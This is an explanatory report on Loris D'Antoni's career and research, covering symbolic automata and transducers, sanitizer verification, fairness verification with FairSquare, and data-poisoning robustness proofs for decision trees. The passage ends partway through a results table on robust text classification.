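# Loris D'Antoni: career and research, from automata theory to the verification of machine learning

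## Education, university posts and awards

Loris D'Antoni is an Italian computer scientist who works on programming languages, the field that studies how people write programs and how to determine what those programs do. He received his PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2015, taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for nine years, and moved to the University of California San Diego in 2024. His research, nearly all of it done with collaborators, began with automata, simple abstract machines that read a sequence of symbols one at a time. He later worked on proofs about machine-learned models, generating programs automatically, and constraining what language models write.

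### Verification and synthesis in one small program

D'Antoni told Microsoft Research (2020) that the main goal of his research was to build tools that help programmers "write software that meets their intent". Before anyone can prove that a program does so, someone has to write the intent down as a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do.

Take a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y:

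`if x > y then return x, otherwise return y`

A first attempt at a specification might require that, for every x and y, the result r is at least x and at least y. This is too weak, because a program that drops any minus signs and adds the two numbers meets both conditions, yet returns 8 when given 3 and 5. A third condition, that r must equal x or y, rules that program out. Together, the three conditions determine the right answer for every input without specifying how the program finds it.

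Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input covered. Testing cannot do this here, because if x and y are 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 possible pairs, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to test. A proof needs two cases, which together cover every pair. If x > y, the program returns x, which is at least x, at least y, and equal to x. Otherwise, y is at least as large as x and the program returns y, so the conditions hold again.

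A verifier is a tool that attempts such proofs automatically. It is sound if its "yes" answers are always correct. To see how soundness can fail, suppose a programmer replaces the test `x > y` with `x - y > 0`. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and on many machines a larger result wraps round to a negative number. If x is two billion and y is minus two billion, the difference should be four billion but is computed as −294,967,296. The test fails, and the program returns y, the smaller number. A verifier that treats integers as unlimited would approve this program, so it is unsound for a machine where results wrap round.

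A verifier is complete if it can prove every true instance of the property, and many useful verifiers are not. For example, a verifier might track only a range for each quantity. If x and y both lie between −10 and 10, it correctly computes that r does too. But these ranges can't show that r is at least x, because they allow r to be −10 while x is 10. The verifier is sound, but it is incomplete because it has to return "don't know" for a correct program. Designers often accept this, since a missed proof usually does less harm than a false one. For programming languages in general, results going back to Alan Turing in 1936 rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish.

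Program synthesis generates a program automatically from a specification. The user supplies the three conditions and, usually, a grammar of permitted building blocks, such as x, y, addition, comparisons and "if … then … otherwise". A basic synthesizer tries the shortest candidates first. The candidate "x" fails when x is 0 and y is 1, and "y" fails when x is 1 and y is 0. The candidate "x + y" is correct on both of those inputs but fails when x and y are both 1. The synthesizer keeps the failing inputs and uses them to discard later candidates quickly. Any candidate that survives goes to a verifier, which either proves it correct or produces a new failing input, and the search eventually finds the program above.

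If the grammar leaves out "if", no answer exists, because no sum of x's and y's equals the larger number on every input. The synthesizer would then keep trying candidates forever without establishing that the task is impossible.

### Turin and Pennsylvania

D'Antoni earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Turin in 2008 and a master's there in 2010. Mariangiola Dezani-Ciancaglini, a theoretical computer scientist at Turin, advised him through both degrees. She introduced him to programming languages, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New CS professor D'Antoni works to make programming simpler* (2015). In UC San Diego's *“Great Department, Great People!” Accomplished Computer Scientist Loris D’Antoni’s Path to CSE* (2025), D'Antoni says he did not know academia was a possible career until a professor approached him. Dezani also put him in touch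 with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

His doctoral adviser there was Rajeev Alur, a specialist in formal methods and automata who received the Donald E. Knuth Prize in 2024 for contributions to the foundations of computer science. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Alur (2025) dates D'Antoni's PhD to the summer of 2015. The dissertation was about automata and transducers, which are automata that also produce output. D'Antoni's main collaborator on this work outside Pennsylvania was Margus Veanes, a researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, where D'Antoni did two internships during graduate school.

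After those internships he considered becoming a full-time researcher, but he returned to a university because he wanted to teach. In graduate school he had built AutomataTutor with colleagues from Pennsylvania, Microsoft Research, the University of Illinois and the University of California, Berkeley. The software grades students' exercises on finite automata, a standard topic in computer science degrees, and gives them feedback on their mistakes. By December 2015 it had about 6,000 users, and D'Antoni estimated that 16 or 17 schools on four continents used it.

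### Wisconsin

D'Antoni started at Wisconsin as an assistant professor in autumn 2015. He was then working on a tool that would watch programmers write code and learn from mistakes other people had made and fixed. Microsoft Research still listed him as an assistant professor in 2020, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Loris D’Antoni*, which marks a 2021 award, lists him as an associate professor.

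D'Antoni's most important research colleagues at Wisconsin were Aws Albarghouthi and Thomas Reps. Albarghouthi, who had arrived in January 2015, worked with him on proofs about machine-learned models. Reps, a senior member of the department who specializes in program analysis, worked with him on program synthesis.

D'Antoni has described himself on his home page as a co-founder of madPL (Madison Programming Languages), the group they all belonged to. But according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison story from his first semester, he was the second new professor that year to join a programming-languages group that already had a top-ten national ranking and whose members included Reps, Somesh Jha, Ben Liblit and Albarghouthi. He may well have helped to set up madPL under that name, which would make both accounts true, but this is a guess.

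D'Antoni's teaching stayed close to his research. He lists two courses for his Wisconsin years in *Loris D'Antoni*. He taught an introduction to programming languages and compilers seven times between 2016 and 2023, and a course on program verification and synthesis six times, beginning in his first semester.

### The move to San Diego

D'Antoni's move to UC San Diego began in 2021, when he started arranging a sabbatical in San Diego with Nadia Polikarpova, a computer scientist at the university who also works on program synthesis. The sabbatical fell through, but by then he had got to know several members of the department and found them collegial and supportive of one another. He told UC San Diego that he then thought, "Great department, great people, maybe I should just move there!" He also liked the city, which he describes as a bonus.

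He joined the department as an associate professor in 2024 and became a member of its Programming Systems Group, which includes Polikarpova. He has since taught courses on program synthesis and the principles of programming languages. His course list for autumn 2026 adds an introduction to artificial intelligence, with an undergraduate course number, that covers search and reasoning.

D'Antoni became a full professor at UC San Diego in 2026, though public records don't show the exact date. The university's profile of him, *Loris D'Antoni*, still listed him as an associate professor in early May. His own page listed him as "Professor" by 26 June, but the university's profile kept the old rank until at least 17 July and was changed by 11 August. The university was probably slow to update its website.

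D'Antoni has also held a position at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, without leaving academia. UC San Diego's *2024 New Faculty* (2024) lists him as a former visiting academic there, and the university's profile from April 2025 describes him as a current scholar at the company. The two titles suggest that his connection with the company continued in a different role.

### Awards

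D'Antoni's first award, the Morris and Dorothy Rubinoff Award, was for a dissertation in automata theory. Alur describes the award as the prize for the best PhD thesis in the University of Pennsylvania's computer science department. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Loris D'Antoni* gives the narrower criterion that the thesis must have led, or could lead, to innovative applications of computer technology.

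D'Antoni received two awards in 2017, according to UC San Diego. The first was a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic computing research in the United States. CAREER awards support the research and teaching of faculty members early in their careers. The second was a Google research award, a grant for university researchers. Google lists D'Antoni as a recipient under software engineering and programming languages.

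D'Antoni received three more awards in 2020. One was a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship, which is for promising new faculty and went to five of 185 nominees that year. *Investing in leading minds*, a Microsoft Research post about the previous year's round, describes the fellowship as an unrestricted gift of $100,000 a year for two years, which fellows can spend on students, equipment or other research needs. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, then chair of computer sciences at Wisconsin, said that no one from the university had won the fellowship before.

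The other two awards of 2020 came from Facebook's programme for research on probability and programming. Meta Research's *Announcing the winners of the 2020 Probability and Programming research awards* (2020) lists the titles of the 19 winning proposals, which Facebook chose from 70. D'Antoni and Albarghouthi had submitted two of the winners together. One was about robustness in models that work on discrete data. A model is robust if its prediction stays the same under a stated set of changes. The other was about proving robustness to data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data to change what a model learns. Reps and Jordan Henkel won an award together in the same round, and Justin Hsu won another, so four of the 19 went to Wisconsin.

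D'Antoni received an Amazon Research Award in 2021, according to UC San Diego. Amazon Science says the scheme funds research proposals in a range of areas, with up to four calls a year. In the same year, his own college at Wisconsin, the College of Letters & Science, gave him its Phillip R. Certain and Gary D. Sandefur Distinguished Faculty Award.

D'Antoni's home page also lists him as a Jacobs Faculty Scholar, a title named after UC San Diego's engineering school. The university's list of *Faculty Scholars and Fellows* did not include him in August 2026, so this report relies on his own page for the title.

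## Symbolic automata and transducers: the doctoral work at Pennsylvania

A finite automaton is a graph whose nodes are called states, with one start state and one or more final states. Each edge carries a letter, and the automaton accepts a string if its letters spell a path from the start state to a final state. D'Antoni's award-winning dissertation, *Programming Using Automata and Transducers* (2015), gives an example over the four letters of DNA. The automaton has a single state, both start and final, with one edge back to itself for T and another for G, so it accepts exactly the strings that contain no A or C.

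Automata are less powerful than general programs, which makes it easier to prove things about them. Given two automata, an algorithm can build a third that accepts only the strings both accept, or decide whether the two accept the same strings. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs accept the same strings. If a programmer can express a function as an automaton, an algorithm can answer many questions about its behaviour on all inputs.

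Using one edge per letter works for a small alphabet such as DNA's, but text in the common UTF-16 format uses 2^16, or 65,536, different symbols. D'Antoni notes on his UC San Diego page, *Symbolic Automata*, that a deterministic automaton (one that never has a choice of edges) may then need 65,536 edges out of every state. An automaton that reads lists of integers could need infinitely many.

### Conditions instead of letters

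A symbolic automaton has a condition on each edge, such as "x is a digit" or "x > 0", and one edge covers every symbol that meets the condition. The conditions, or predicates, must come from an effective Boolean algebra, which consists of a possibly infinite set D of symbols and a set of predicates, each true of a subset of D. If φ and ψ are predicates, then "φ and ψ", "φ or ψ" and "not φ" must be predicates too. There must also be an algorithm that determines whether a predicate is satisfiable, meaning that at least one symbol in D makes it true. Such algorithms exist for conditions on integers built from addition and comparison. Programs called SMT solvers implement them, and D'Antoni and his co-authors mostly use Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research.

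In *The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, D'Antoni and Veanes illustrate this with two automata on lists of integers. The first accepts lists of positive numbers. It has one state, p, with an edge back to itself for "x > 0". The second accepts lists of even length that contain only odd numbers. It has a start state e, which is also final, and a state o, with an edge in each direction between them for "x is odd". It accepts [1, 3, 5, 3], but rejects [1, 3, 5] because its length is odd and [51, 26] because no edge matches 26.

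An algorithm intersects the two by pairing their states and joining their conditions with "and". The result has states (p, e) and (p, o), and both edges now require "x > 0 and x is odd". Before keeping an edge, the algorithm uses the solver to check whether the combined condition is satisfiable, which doesn't require going through the integers one by one. Here the number 1 satisfies it. If the first automaton had instead required multiples of four, the combined condition would have been unsatisfiable, because no multiple of four is odd. The algorithm would then have dropped both edges, leaving an automaton that accepts only the empty list.

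Making an automaton deterministic can cost much more. Suppose an automaton accepts lists whose numbers are all odd or all positive. From the start it can move to state a on an odd number or to state b on a positive one, and it then stays there as long as the numbers keep meeting the same condition. All three states are final. If the first number is 3, it can go either way. A deterministic version has to keep track of every state the original could be in, and for that it needs conditions that don't overlap:

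| First number | Example | Possible states afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| odd and positive | 3 | a or b |
| odd but not positive | −3 | a |
| positive but not odd | 4 | b |
| neither | −4 | none |

After 3, reading 4 rules out a but leaves b, so the automaton accepts [3, 4]. It rejects [−3, 4] because only a is possible after −3, and 4 is not odd.

These non-overlapping combinations are called minterms. With k predicates there can be 2^k of them, so 20 predicates could produce more than a million. This adds to the growth that ordinary automata already have, where n states can turn into 2^n sets of states. The solver removes impossible combinations. For example, "x > 0" and "x > 5" produce three minterms rather than four, because no number is above 5 without being above 0.

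Minterms also explain why an infinite alphabet is manageable. In the example, 1 and 3 satisfy the same conditions, so the automaton treats them as the same letter. One could compute all the minterms first and then use textbook algorithms on an ordinary automaton, but computing the minterms may take exponential time.

### Transducers before D'Antoni

Before D'Antoni worked on the symbolic approach, Veanes, Hooimeijer and colleagues had applied it to transducers in *Symbolic Finite State Transducers* (2012). Each edge of a symbolic transducer has a condition on the symbol it reads and a function that computes the output, for example "if x > 0, write x twice". They showed how to compose two transducers, so that the output of one becomes the input of the other. They also gave an algorithm that decides whether two transducers are equivalent, as long as each produces at most one output per input.

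Several of the same researchers had built BEK, a language for writing sanitizers, the functions that websites use to make untrusted text harmless. Sanitizers are easy to get wrong. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues report in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* that Internet Explorer's filter against script attacks made attacks possible by turning some pages without JavaScript into pages with valid JavaScript.

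D'Antoni extended this work to programs that BEK could not handle well, partly during his internships with Veanes. He describes the dissertation as the culmination of a long collaboration with Alur and Veanes, with contributions from Benjamin Livshits and David Molnar.

### BEX and the correctness of text encoders

BEX is a language for programs that translate between text formats such as BASE64, which email uses to send arbitrary data as plain characters. A BASE64 encoder reads three bytes, or 24 bits, and splits them into four groups of six bits, each of which selects a character. For example, "Man" becomes "TWFu". The W depends on the last two bits of "M" and the first four bits of "a", so a transducer that reads one byte at a time has to store leftover bits in its states. With larger alphabets, the number of states grows very quickly.

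D'Antoni and Veanes avoided this with extended symbolic transducers, whose edges can read several symbols at once. The specification requires the encoder and decoder to undo each other. To check one direction, BEX composes the encoder with the decoder and tests whether the result is equivalent to a program that returns its input unchanged. D'Antoni reports that they used BEX to verify coders for BASE16, BASE32, BASE64 and UTF-8, the main format for text on the internet. Each program is less than 50 lines long.

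Both directions matter for security. In UTF-8 the correct encoding of "/" is the single byte 2F (in hexadecimal), but some faulty decoders also accepted the two bytes C0 AF. Attackers could use these bytes to get "../../" past a check in Microsoft's IIS web server. Encoding and then decoding would not reveal this fault, because a correct encoder never produces C0 AF. Decoding first does reveal it, because C0 AF becomes "/", which the encoder turns into 2F instead of the original bytes.

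D'Antoni and Veanes had proved in 2013, in *Static Analysis of String Encoders and Decoders*, that a UTF-8 encoder and decoder written in BEK invert each other in both directions. The encoder had five states and 11 edges, where an ordinary transducer would need 65,536 edges, and the decoder had 1,284 states and 6,371 edges. An older method, which explored every value the programs could hold in memory, took 82 seconds for one direction and 134 for the other. The new method merged steps into edges that read several symbols and took 0.123 and 0.215 seconds, more than 600 times faster. Separate checks, each taking less than 0.4 seconds, showed that the programs accept exactly the valid inputs.

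The proof applies to the BEK programs, but a website would run JavaScript or C# that a compiler generates from them. D'Antoni and Veanes acknowledge that a compiler bug could break the guarantee.

They also tested longer chains, because some attackers encode their input twice. The method could handle nine rounds of encoding followed by nine of decoding. When decoding came first, they stopped at three rounds because the number of symbols an edge had to read doubled with each round, from 4 to 8 to 16.

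### What reading two symbols costs

Edges that read two symbols add no power to an automaton over a finite alphabet, because one can replace each with pairs of ordinary edges, using an in-between state for every possible first symbol. Over the integers, this would take infinitely many states. For example, an automaton with a single edge that reads two numbers and requires them to be equal accepts lists of equal pairs, such as [3, 3, 8, 8], but no symbolic automaton that reads one number at a time can accept exactly these lists.

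Because of this extra power, no algorithm can always decide whether two of these transducers are equivalent, as D'Antoni and Veanes showed in *Equivalence of Extended Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2013). The reason is easier to see with a related undecidable question, whether two extended automata accept any list in common.

Suppose each element of a list is a snapshot of a running program, recording which line it has reached and the values of its variables. One automaton reads the snapshots in pairs (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) and checks that the program gets from one to the other in a single step. The other automaton checks the remaining pairs (second and third, fourth and fifth, and so on) in the same way, and also checks that the first snapshot is a valid start and that the program has halted by the last. A list that both accept is a complete record of a run that halts.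 An algorithm that could always tell whether such a list exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

In *Extended symbolic finite automata and transducers*, D'Antoni and Veanes found a restriction under which an algorithm can again decide equivalence. In what they call a Cartesian transducer, the condition on an edge must consist of separate conditions on each symbol, so "x is a byte and y is a byte" is allowed but "x = y" is not. BASE64 meets the restriction because only its outputs mix bits from different bytes. Composition is still a problem, and the dissertation's algorithm for it is sound but incomplete, so it may fail even when a composed transducer exists.

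### FAST and programs that transform trees

FAST, which D'Antoni designed with Veanes, Livshits and Molnar, is a language for writing programs that transform trees. Web pages are trees because each element can contain others. Here too, conditions greatly reduce the number of rules needed. The paper *Fast* reports that an ordinary automaton would need 6 × 65,535 rules, almost 400,000, just to check that an element's tag is not "script".

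Their main example is a small sanitizer that deletes script elements and puts a backslash before quotation marks. To verify it, they defined bad outputs as trees that still contain a script element, and had FAST compute every input that leads to one. There should have been none, but FAST returned a page with two script elements side by side. The rule for deleting a script element copied whatever followed it without sanitizing it. When they fixed the rule, the check succeeded. The bug was in their own demonstration program, not in a sanitizer people used, so it is evidence only that the method can catch such mistakes.

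They also wrote a fuller sanitizer in 200 lines and compared it with HTML Purifier, which has about 10,000 lines of PHP. The two were about equally fast on pages from ten websites. The difference in length is impressive, but it's hard to know how much of it is due to FAST. They only spot-checked the outputs by hand and did not prove that the fuller sanitizer was correct.

The other large test involved augmented-reality apps that label things in the user's surroundings. Two of these "taggers" conflict if they can both label the same object. The test covered all 4,950 pairs of 100 randomly generated taggers, and 222 pairs conflicted. A check took 193 milliseconds on average, although one step took up to 33 seconds. At the average speed, checking a new app against 10,000 others would take a little over half an hour. Real apps might be easier or harder to check than random ones.

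FAST can also prove facts about ordinary list-processing functions. One function in the paper adds 5 to every number and takes the remainder after dividing by 26, and another deletes the odd numbers. Applying the first, then the second, then both again always produces an empty list. Only even numbers remain after the first deletion. Adding 5 makes them odd, and they stay odd after taking the remainder because 26 is even, so the second deletion removes them all. FAST proved that this holds for every list in less than 10 milliseconds.

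### Nested data in a single pass

D'Antoni and Alur studied nested data, such as XML documents, where every opening tag needs a matching closing tag. A visibly pushdown automaton stores a symbol on a stack at each opening tag and retrieves it at the matching closing tag. In the symbolic version, an edge can require the two tags to have the same name, so a single edge covers every name.

Symbolic visibly pushdown automata also compare two symbols, which caused problems for extended automata, but they keep the good properties. They can be intersected, complemented and made deterministic, and an algorithm can decide whether one accepts any input. The construction with program snapshots relies on two automata pairing the symbols in different ways, which is impossible here because the input determines which symbols form a pair.

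D'Antoni and Alur also developed streaming tree transducers, which transform nested data in one pass from left to right. Most earlier models that could express equally complex transformations needed several passes. An ordinary finite-state transducer cannot even reverse a list, because the first symbol of the output is the last symbol of the input. A streaming transducer can store partial output in variables, so it reverses a list by putting each new symbol in front of what it has stored and writing out the result at the end.

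Alur and D'Antoni proved that equivalence of streaming tree transducers is decidable in nondeterministic exponential time, which is roughly exponential time on a machine that can always guess correctly. This is far too slow for large transducers in the worst case, but it was the first upper bound for this class of transformations that did not involve a tower of exponentials of unlimited height.

### Minimizing and learning symbolic automata

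Adapting textbook algorithms to automata whose transitions carry conditions instead of single letters can change which algorithm is best. In a 2014 paper, D'Antoni and Veanes studied minimization, which means finding the smallest deterministic automaton that accepts the same strings as a given one. For ordinary automata with n states and k letters, Hopcroft's algorithm takes time proportional to kn log n, which is faster than Moore's algorithm, whose time is proportional to kn².

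Hopcroft's algorithm goes through the alphabet letter by letter, so they replaced that step with questions to the solver. If an automaton has m edges, its largest predicate has size ℓ, and f(ℓ) is the time the solver needs for a predicate of that size, the symbolic versions compare as follows:

- Moore: mn · f(ℓ)
- Hopcroft: m log n · f(nℓ)

Hopcroft's version needs fewer satisfiability checks, but the predicates it checks can be n times as long, where n is the number of states. Neither version is always better in theory, though D'Antoni and Veanes report that Hopcroft's is faster in practice.

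With George Argyros, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, D'Antoni worked on learning a symbolic automaton from a program whose code is hidden. The learning algorithm can check whether the program accepts a particular string and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the algorithm receives a string that the automaton misclassifies. Classical methods try every letter, so the number of queries grows with the alphabet. *Symbolic Model Learning* (Argyros, 2019) describes their alternative, MAT*, which uses a separate learning algorithm for the predicates on the automaton's edges. That algorithm might propose "x > 0" after the program accepts 5 and rejects −2, then revise the predicate if a counterexample turns up. Using a wider set of learning and testing tools, Argyros found more than 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in web application firewalls.

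In the talk *The Power of Symbolic Automata*, D'Antoni (2016) said that Z3, one of the tools symbolic automata depend on, had itself incorporated them to solve constraints on sequences. By 2021 Microsoft was using a text-search tool based on similar ideas every day in Azure, its cloud service, to look for exposed credentials and other sensitive content.

D'Antoni later returned to transducers in work on program synthesis. In *Synthesizing Transducers from Complex Specifications*, Grover, Ehlers and D'Antoni (2022) observed that existing tools generate text-processing programs in languages that make synthesis easy but verification hard. They generated transducers instead, so that the results would be suitable for verification.

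### Grading automata homework

AutomataTutor, the teaching tool that D'Antoni helped build, covers the ordinary automata taught in a first course. Checking a student's answer means testing whether it is equivalent to the model answer. Suppose an exercise asks for an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, and a student's automaton wrongly rejects the empty string. An algorithm can build an automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two answers disagree. The shortest of these, the empty string, is a counterexample to show the student.

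Partial credit is harder because testing equivalence only shows whether an answer is right, and a grader also needs to measure how wrong it is. The grader could count the changes needed to repair the automaton, or estimate the share of strings the automaton gets wrong. The student in the example would do well on either measure, since making the start state final might be the only repair needed. D'Antoni told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that students like the tool a lot and that it "gets undergrads excited about doing research".

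## Proving fairness and robustness of machine-learned models at Wisconsin

At Wisconsin, D'Antoni began to verify programs that learning algorithms had produced from data. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can be simple even when no person wrote it. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to an answer. If someone defines "fair", a verifier can check whether such a program is fair, much as it can check whether a program ever divides by zero.

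Albarghouthi and D'Antoni set out this approach in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), written with Samuel Drews, also of Wisconsin, and Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research. They distinguished group fairness, which compares how often a program favours members of different groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people. Their tool handled only group fairness. Researchers disagree about which definition is right, and Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues wrote in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) that they did not mean to add to that debate.

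### FairSquare and the hiring example

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, illustrated their tool of the same name with a program that decides whom to hire. FairSquare also needs a population model, which is a second program that generates random applicants. In the example, it works as follows:

- College rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and lower is better.
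- Experience has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5.
- Ethnicity is, crudely, a number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Applicants above 10 count as the minority, and the model adds 5 to their college rank.

All three numbers follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The decision program hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5, so someone from the 12th-ranked college needs more than seven years of experience. The specification requires the hiring rate for the minority to be more than 90% of the rate for everyone else.

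The program does not use ethnicity, but it still fails the fairness test. Minority applicants tend to come from lower-ranked colleges, so they need more experience to get the job. Under this population model, the program hires about 9.0% of them and 18.6% of the others, a ratio of 0.48. The researchers then changed the program to multiply experience by five before subtracting the college rank. This raised the rates to about 82% and 87%, a ratio of 0.95, and FairSquare proved the new version fair. But the new version also hires more than four times as many people, so few employers would accept it as a repair.

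### Bounding a probability with boxes

To check the ratio, FairSquare needs the probability that the program will hire someone from each group. On a chart of non-minority applicants, with college rank on one axis and experience on the other, those who get the job fill a region with a slanted edge. The probability of an irregular region is generally hard to calculate, but the probability of a rectangle is easy because the model draws rank and experience independently, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

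For example, the program hires everyone with a college rank of 10 or lower and more than 5 years of experience. Among non-minority applicants, 6.7% have such a rank and 84.1% have that much experience, so this box contains 5.6% of them. Another box, for ranks between 10 and 15 and more than 10 years of experience, adds 4.6%, so the hiring rate for non-minority applicants is at least 10.2%.

Boxes of rejected applicants give an upper limit on the hiring rate. The program rejects everyone with a rank above 20 and at most 15 years of experience. That box contains 58.2% of non-minority applicants, so their hiring rate is at most 41.8%. FairSquare uses the solver Z3 to find more boxes, which narrow the range towards the true figure of 18.6%. It stops once the ranges for both groups show whether the ratio of their hiring rates is above 0.9.

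Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that the ranges converge to the exact probabilities. The method is therefore sound, and complete unless the ratio lies exactly on the threshold. An outside auditor can also check the boxes without trusting FairSquare.

### Testing FairSquare on real data

The researchers used a public dataset to test FairSquare on classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A classifier counted as fair if its rate of "high income" predictions for women was more than 0.85 times its rate for men. Combining 13 classifiers with three population models gave 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 of them within 15 minutes each, proving the classifier fair in 21 and unfair in 11. Two other tools with exact guarantees solved far fewer, although FairSquare could not solve the problems that one of them had handled in earlier tests.

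None of the decision trees used a person's sex, but several were unfair because they used attributes correlated with it. The result also depended on the population model. When the model treated all attributes as independent, every classifier that FairSquare could reach a verdict on was fair, but several of the same classifiers were unfair under the two more realistic models.

Adjusting two of the unfair classifiers in favour of women made them fair under all three models. Their accuracy fell from 79% to 76% for one and to 78% for the other.

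Albarghouthi and colleagues hoped that organizations that use algorithms for sensitive decisions would one day have to prove them fair. In 2016 they had suggested that a government agency could publish an official population model, perhaps based on census data. This would prevent companies from choosing whichever model made their software look fair. But a national model might not describe the applicants for a particular job well, and FairSquare's results show how much the choice of population model can matter.

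### VeriFair and the problem of scale

FairSquare was also far too slow for large models. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) pointed out in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* that FairSquare's largest neural network had 37 parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Their tool, VeriFair, handled networks with about 16 million.

Without analysing the classifier's code, VeriFair generates random people from the population model, runs the classifier on them, and estimates the rate for each group with a margin of error. It keeps sampling until the margins are too small to change the answer. The result could still be wrong if the sample is very unusual, but the user can set a limit on that risk.

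The large test used a network that recognizes sketches of dogs. Bastani and colleagues used VeriFair to check whether the network recognized drawings by people outside the United States at least 85% as often as drawings by Americans. It recognized them about 59% as often, so it failed. The check took about ten minutes, with the chance of error set to one in ten billion. VeriFair also finished all 39 of FairSquare's problems, each within 200 seconds.

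FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory, but the difference hardly matters in practice, because a population model is itself estimated from data and its errors are likely to matter far more than a one-in-ten-billion risk of error. Both tools struggle when the ratio is very close to the threshold. VeriFair had still not finished after 96 hours when the threshold was set at 0.59 for the sketch network.

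### Antidote and poisoned training data

In a data-poisoning attack, someone might add examples to a public dataset so that a malware detector trained on it fails to flag certain programs. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presented Antidote, a tool that can prove such an attack would not have changed a particular prediction.

Suppose an attacker may have added up to n examples to a training set T. Nobody knows which ones, so the clean training set could be T with any n or fewer examples removed. If L is the learning algorithm, its prediction for an input x is robust when

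L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ ⊆ T with |T \ T′| ≤ n.

In other words, x gets the same label whichever of these sets the algorithm learns from. The label may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake with or without the attacker. The definition also covers only attackers who add examples, not those who alter or delete existing ones.

The researchers give an example with 13 numbers, 0 to 4 and 7 to 14, each labelled white or black. The learning algorithm may use only one test, and it picks the one that separates the colours best, "x ≤ 10". Nine numbers pass this test, seven white and two black. The other four are black. The tree therefore labels a new number, 5, as white with probability 7/9, or 0.78.

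Suppose up to two of the 13 points could be malicious. There is one way to remove none, 13 ways to remove one, and 78 ways to remove two, which makes 92 possible datasets. A computer could easily train a tree on each of them, but with 1,000 points and up to 10 removals there would be about 10^23 datasets.

Antidote represents all the datasets at once as a training set paired with the number of points that may be removed from it, starting with (13 points, 2). Whichever points are removed, "x ≤ 10" remains a best test, and the input 5 passes it. Antidote then moves to the points that pass the test, giving (9 points, 2), because both malicious points could be among those nine. The probability of white is lowest if both removed points are white, which leaves five white points out of seven (0.71), and highest if both are black, which leaves only white points (1). Every value in this range is above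 one half, so all 92 trees label 5 as white.

This technique, called abstract interpretation, runs a program on a compact description of many possible states at once, chosen to include every real state. Here the program is the learning algorithm, and each state is a training set. Antidote saves further work by following only the branch of the tree that the input takes.

The description can include impossible states, which is why Antidote is sound but incomplete. Suppose Antidote can't determine whether the best test is "x ≤ 3" or "x ≤ 4", and the input is 4. Depending on the test, the input ends up with the points above 3 or with those up to 4. In one of the paper's examples, each of these sets has five points, one of them removable. The smallest description that covers both sets has nine points, five of them removable, so Antidote has to allow for five malicious points instead of one. It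 can avoid this by keeping the possibilities separate, but that takes more time and memory.

### What Antidote could prove

The most demanding experiments used 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. With trees of depth 2, which apply at most two tests to each image, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 predictions were robust to 64 poisoned examples, about half a percent of the training set. The other 62 may or may not be robust. The proofs took about 13 minutes on average, and each covered more than 10^174 possible training sets.

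Deeper trees were much harder. At depth 3, every attempt on these greyscale images timed out after an hour, even with only 0.05% of the data poisoned. Each pixel's brightness can take many values, so the algorithm has many possible tests. When the researchers reduced every pixel to black or white, Antidote proved 52 of 100 predictions robust to 64 poisoned examples at depth 3, in 32 seconds on average. A faster version that merged the possibilities took less than a second but proved only 15 predictions robust.

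The trees were at most four tests deep, although even trees of depth 2 were 97.6% accurate on this simple task. A larger limitation is that Antidote checks one prediction at a time, so a company would need a new proof for every prediction it wanted to protect.

### A3T and changes to text

A model can also fail because someone changes its input after training. Typing errors or synonyms can change a language classifier's answer even though a human reader would barely notice them. Yuhao Zhang, who was also at Wisconsin, worked with Albarghouthi and D'Antoni to develop A3T, a way of training neural networks to withstand such changes (*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, 2020).

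The user first specifies the allowed changes and how many times each may occur. If the specification allows one deletion of a common word such as "are" or "at", then "They are at school" can become "They at school" or "They are school". Two deletions also allow "They school".

Training normally reduces a network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. To make the network robust, training should reduce the highest loss over all allowed versions of each text, but there are usually too many versions to try. Searching for harmful versions may miss the worst one and so underestimate this loss. Abstraction replaces each character with a range of values that covers all its possible substitutes, then runs the network on those ranges. This includes every version but overestimates the loss because the ranges also allow combinations that can't occur.

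A3T divides the changes between search and abstraction. For example, it can search for the swaps of adjacent characters that most worsen the network's predictions, then use abstraction to cover every allowed substitution in the resulting texts. Substitutions suit abstraction because the other characters stay where they are. Deletions and insertions shift every character after them, which A3T's abstraction can't handle, so A3T uses search for them.

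Zhang and colleagues tested A3T on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. They measured worst-case accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the network classifies every allowed version of the text correctly. Each test allowed up to two substitutions of a character by its neighbour on the keyboard, plus up to two changes of another kind:

| Other change allowed | Normal training | Search only | A3T |
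| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap adjacent characters | 60.1% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Delete a character | 62.5% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Insert a neighbouring character | 59.0% | 82.6% | 86.5% |

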